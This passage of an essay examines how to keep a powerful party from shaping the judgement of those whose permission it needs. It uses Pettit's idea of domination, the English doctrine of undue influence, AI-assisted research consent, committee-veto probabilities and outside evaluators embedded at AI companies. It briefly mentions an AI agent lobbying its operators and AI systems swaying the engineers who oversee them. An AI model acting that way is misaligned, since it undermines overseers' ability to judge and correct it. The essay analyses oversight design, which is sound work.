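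## Keeping the power to shape judgement away from the party that needs permission

Mill was more willing to restrict the people who ran pubs than the people who drank in them. Separating roles follows the same preference, because it limits what the powerful party controls. Like a ban on manipulation, it is a way to deny premise 3, but it works in advance, so nobody has to judge each conversation afterwards.

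### The prisoner and the doorkeeper

The philosopher Philip Pettit has given this approach its best-known moral basis. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is free only if nobody can interfere in her choices at will, whether or not anyone does. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because everything she does depends on his staying kind. Pettit calls this domination. He counts force and threats as interference, but also fixing the agenda, shaping people's beliefs or desires by deception or other non-rational means, and rigging the consequences of what they do. A party with these powers controls most of the conditions of refusal.

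In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit supports this view by extending an argument of Isaiah Berlin's. Suppose a prisoner's cell has two doors, and the keeper has locked the one the prisoner wants to use. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, the prisoner could free himself by learning to prefer the other door. Berlin found this absurd, and concluded that a free person needs both doors open, even the one he doesn't want to use. Now suppose the prisoner flatters the keeper into unlocking both. If open doors were enough, flattery would have made him free. Pettit finds this just as absurd, since the keeper can lock the doors again when his mood changes. For the prisoner to be free, both doors must therefore stay open regardless of what he or the keeper wants.

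By this standard, a veto has to hold even if the powerful party badly wants to go ahead. Turner's test of non-obstruction was about how a person would fare if her own goals were different, while Pettit's argument is about how she would fare if the other side's goals were different. A patient whose surgeon doesn't mind what she decides may get her way every time, but her veto is weak if he could change her mind whenever he wanted. Utility indifference has the same defect, since the compensated factory agent still lobbied its operators once lobbying also raised output.

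Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. This is a serious point for safeguard design. If engineers knew that an AI system would never want to sway them, they would lose useful help and gain almost nothing by keeping it away from their briefings. But they seldom know this, and much of their evidence about the system's motives may come from the system itself.

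### Gifts that call for explanation

English judges have long dealt with people who win someone's trust and then profit from it. Reynolds Porter Chamberlain's *For Richer For Poorer Until Debt Do Us Part* (2001) explains that courts of equity developed the doctrine of undue influence to relieve people who enter transactions because of another person's improper influence. A court may set aside a gift or a contract even if the person who made it was competent, understood what she was signing and was told no lies.

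Such influence is hard to prove, because it usually happens in private and the person under it may go on trusting the other party. The courts therefore let her rely on showing that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for explanation because the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship do not readily account for it. The other party will then normally lose unless he produces evidence that she acted freely. In some relationships, including those of doctor and patient, solicitor and client, and parent and child, the law presumes the influence without evidence. The transaction must still call for explanation, so a doctor would need to produce such evidence if a patient gave him her house, but not if she gave him chocolates at Christmas.

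The doctrine avoids a weakness of ordinary tests of consent, which is that the party that wants permission often applies them itself. It also needs no list of forbidden techniques, because the doctor bears the burden of proof whether he used flattery, fear or some method nobody has thought of. Since he cannot easily prove what he did not do, his best course is to have someone independent advise the patient before he accepts anything.

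### What the bank must do

The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, and later said that he had used undue influence to get her signature.

Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, held that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for explanation, because she often has good reasons to support the business her family lives on. But he also held that a bank must take precautions whenever someone guarantees another person's debts and the relationship between the two is not commercial. If the bank fails to do so and the husband did abuse his influence, the wife can escape the mortgage. For future loans, Lord Nicholls set out roughly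 this procedure:

1. The bank writes to the wife directly, explains that it will need confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and asks her to choose one.
2. The bank sends the solicitor the financial facts, including the purpose of the loan and how much the husband already owes. If the husband refuses to allow this, the loan cannot go ahead.
3. The solicitor meets the wife without her husband, explains in plain language that she could lose her home, and tells her that the decision is hers alone.
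4. The bank waits for the solicitor's written confirmation before it proceeds.

In the private meeting, the husband no longer controls what his wife hears about the loan. The meeting resembles the second consultation that Ruth's doctors would hold after switching off her stimulator, except that a husband's influence may last after he leaves the room. Lord Nicholls recognised this. He wrote that a person may understand a transaction completely and still be acting under someone else's influence, so proof of outside advice does not by itself show that the person acted freely.

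The adviser need not be fully independent, either. The House of Lords allowed the wife's solicitor to also act for her husband or the bank if no conflict of duty arose, partly because a separate solicitor would cost more. A solicitor who hopes for more work from the husband has a reason not to question his wife closely. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, Auchmuty rewrites the judgment from a feminist perspective and begins by saying that such pressure is serious for wives and lenders "because it happens a lot". If she is right, the saving on fees seems a weaker reason to allow a shared solicitor.

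The Supreme Court extended the duty to take precautions in June 2025, in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) adds the case to the leading ones. A couple had borrowed jointly, but about a tenth of the money went to pay off the man's own debts. The court held that a lender must take the *Etridge* precautions if more than a trivial part of a joint loan goes towards one borrower's debts.

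### AI and consent to medical research

A researcher recruiting for a drug trial is in a position somewhat like the husband's, since he wants the signature and also explains what it means. American regulations already require investigators to seek consent only in circumstances that minimise "the possibility of coercion or undue influence". The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI’s Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* proposes going further by barring persuasive AI from obtaining consent to biomedical research. This would keep the system out of the conversation, whereas enforcing the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation would require someone to show what the system did to a volunteer and what harm was likely to follow.

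The persuasion experiments give this proposal some support, because AI systems won over more opponents of a policy than any group of human persuaders did. Volunteers deciding about their own bodies may be harder to persuade, but even a small increase in mistaken agreement matters if the drug turns out to be dangerous.

A complete ban would also have drawbacks. Consent forms are long, and a nervous volunteer might understand a trial better after asking a chatbot twenty questions than after ten minutes with a busy nurse, who may also be keen to fill the trial. Under a narrower separation, an ethics committee, rather than the trial's sponsor, would run the chatbot, and the chatbot's developers would never learn who had signed up. They could then train it on how well volunteers understood the trial, but not on which explanations led them to sign up. A chatbot that had already learned to persuade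 could still do so, which is an argument for a moratorium until someone has tested this arrangement.

### Why five vetoes may be no better than one

Another way to limit a party's power over the refuser is to require several people's permission. Suppose a proposal needs the agreement of all five members of a committee, and the party behind it has an even chance of swaying each of them. If the members respond independently, it sways all five with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. If they all read the same misleading summary, and either all believe it or all reject it, the probability is 50%, the same as for one person.

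Most committees fall somewhere in between. Let c be the probability that a common influence decides the matter for everybody, and n the number of members. The chance that the party sways them all is

c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × (1/2)ⁿ.

The table shows what happens when c is 0, one in five, or 1.

| Members | Always independent | Common influence one time in five | Always a common influence |
|---|---|---|---|
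| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 50% |

If a common influence acts on the committee one time in five, doubling the membership from five to ten lowers the risk only from 12.5% to 10.1%, and adding more members cannot bring it below 10%. Halving how often the influence acts on the original five lowers the risk further, to 7.8%. An organisation with five reviewers should therefore worry less about finding a sixth than about whether all five rely on the same AI-written summary.

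Independence helps only if everyone has to agree. If any one of the five could grant permission, the party would get it 97% of the time from independent members and 50% of the time from members who all respond alike. Requiring unanimity also blocks good proposals. If each member wrongly rejects one good proposal in ten, and they err independently, the five will block 41% of good proposals.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

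AI companies control most of the evidence about their own models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders examine some of that evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors.

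None of these organisations can veto training or releasing a model. They inform people who may be able to object, such as directors, legislators and customers, much as the wife's solicitor informs her without deciding for her. Their value as a separate source of information depends on who controls what they see and publish.

Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to terms quoted by Dmytro Sizov (2026) in a Ukrainian news report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much smaller, six-week arrangement, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-like access. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, under conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The table compares the three arrangements.

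| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on any further requests |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
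| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

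Access to employees matters because employees know which questions to ask. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

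METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider without a veto can still publicly disagree with its host on a question that matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then.

Readers could not check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other AI developers. That reason may well be sound, but outsiders have to take METR's word for its conclusions. Redaction had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier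 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies and stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions it pointed out.

The right to report what a company withheld puts the public in the same position as the judge facing the honest prosecutor. Knowing which test the prosecutor had chosen did not help the judge, but a stricter standard of proof would have made him reveal more. Likewise, a company would have a reason to grant its evaluators' relevant requests if a board or a regulator refused permission whenever the company had turned one down. OpenAI's arrangement goes part of the way, because a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

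Four assessors at OpenAI mostly answer different questions and all depend on the company for access, so they are not equivalent to four independent committee members. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public hears about two leading developers at once.

### Who influences the independent party?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. He points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

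METR can partly answer the charge of dependence. It accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. It has also evaluated some models, including DeepSeek's, without their developers' involvement. But an evaluator that will need access again next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The point about revocable authority is harder to answer. If Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes, METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill, as Pettit's prisoner depends on the good mood of the keeper who leaves the doors open.

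An imperfect outsider can still be useful. A company that has to win over its own engineers, a nonprofit and a board committee needs three kinds of influence, and may fail with one of them. In the committee calculation, each member could be swayed half the time, and independence still brought the risk down to 3%. The practical aim is to keep one party from influencing all the others by the same means, for example by letting someone other than the company choose the evaluators, pay them and settle disputes about access.

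### Power that ought to stay

Separation is a poor remedy where the powerful party's influence is good for the weaker one. Parents shape much of what their children want, and few people would want to stop them. A patient benefits from a doctor who has known her for years, although that doctor also knows how to persuade her.

English law leaves a parent's influence alone but examines what the parent gains by it. Parents don't have to justify bringing up a child to like music, but a parent who accepts a young daughter's inheritance as a gift will have to show that she gave it freely. Medicine sometimes singles out one decision within a relationship in a similar way. In Britain, a person who wants to give a kidney to a relative has to see an independent assessor, who interviews the donor and the recipient both separately and together. This lets someone outside the family hear the donor's answer,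 although the family can still influence it.

Neither device catches a party that takes nothing for itself. Kumar's babysitter gains no inheritance by setting out the paints, and nothing she does on any single afternoon calls for explanation. An AI system that steered a person for her own good over many years would be equally hard to catch, because a court looks for a suspicious transaction and there might never be one.

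Kumar's tentative answer, a full commitment to egalitarianism and joint decisions, would reduce the inequality instead of guarding against its effects. Levinson and Pozen make a related argument about American law. They argue that reforming the rules of consent will typically fail to protect vulnerable people, because the problem is the inequalities of power and information behind their agreements. One strategy they discuss is to change those inequalities, which they say means accepting trade-offs between some people's consent and other people's. For instance, a union that gives workers real power to refuse an employer's terms may also bind a worker who would have accepted them.

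Kumar acknowledges a difficulty with his own answer. The parties would have to agree on how to make decisions together, and because they are unequal now, the stronger one could shape the rules meant to restrain it. Something like this has happened with the embedded evaluators, who negotiated their terms with companies that were free to turn them away. In *Etridge*, a court that neither the banks nor the wives controlled set the terms for both, so the wives did not have to negotiate with the banks.
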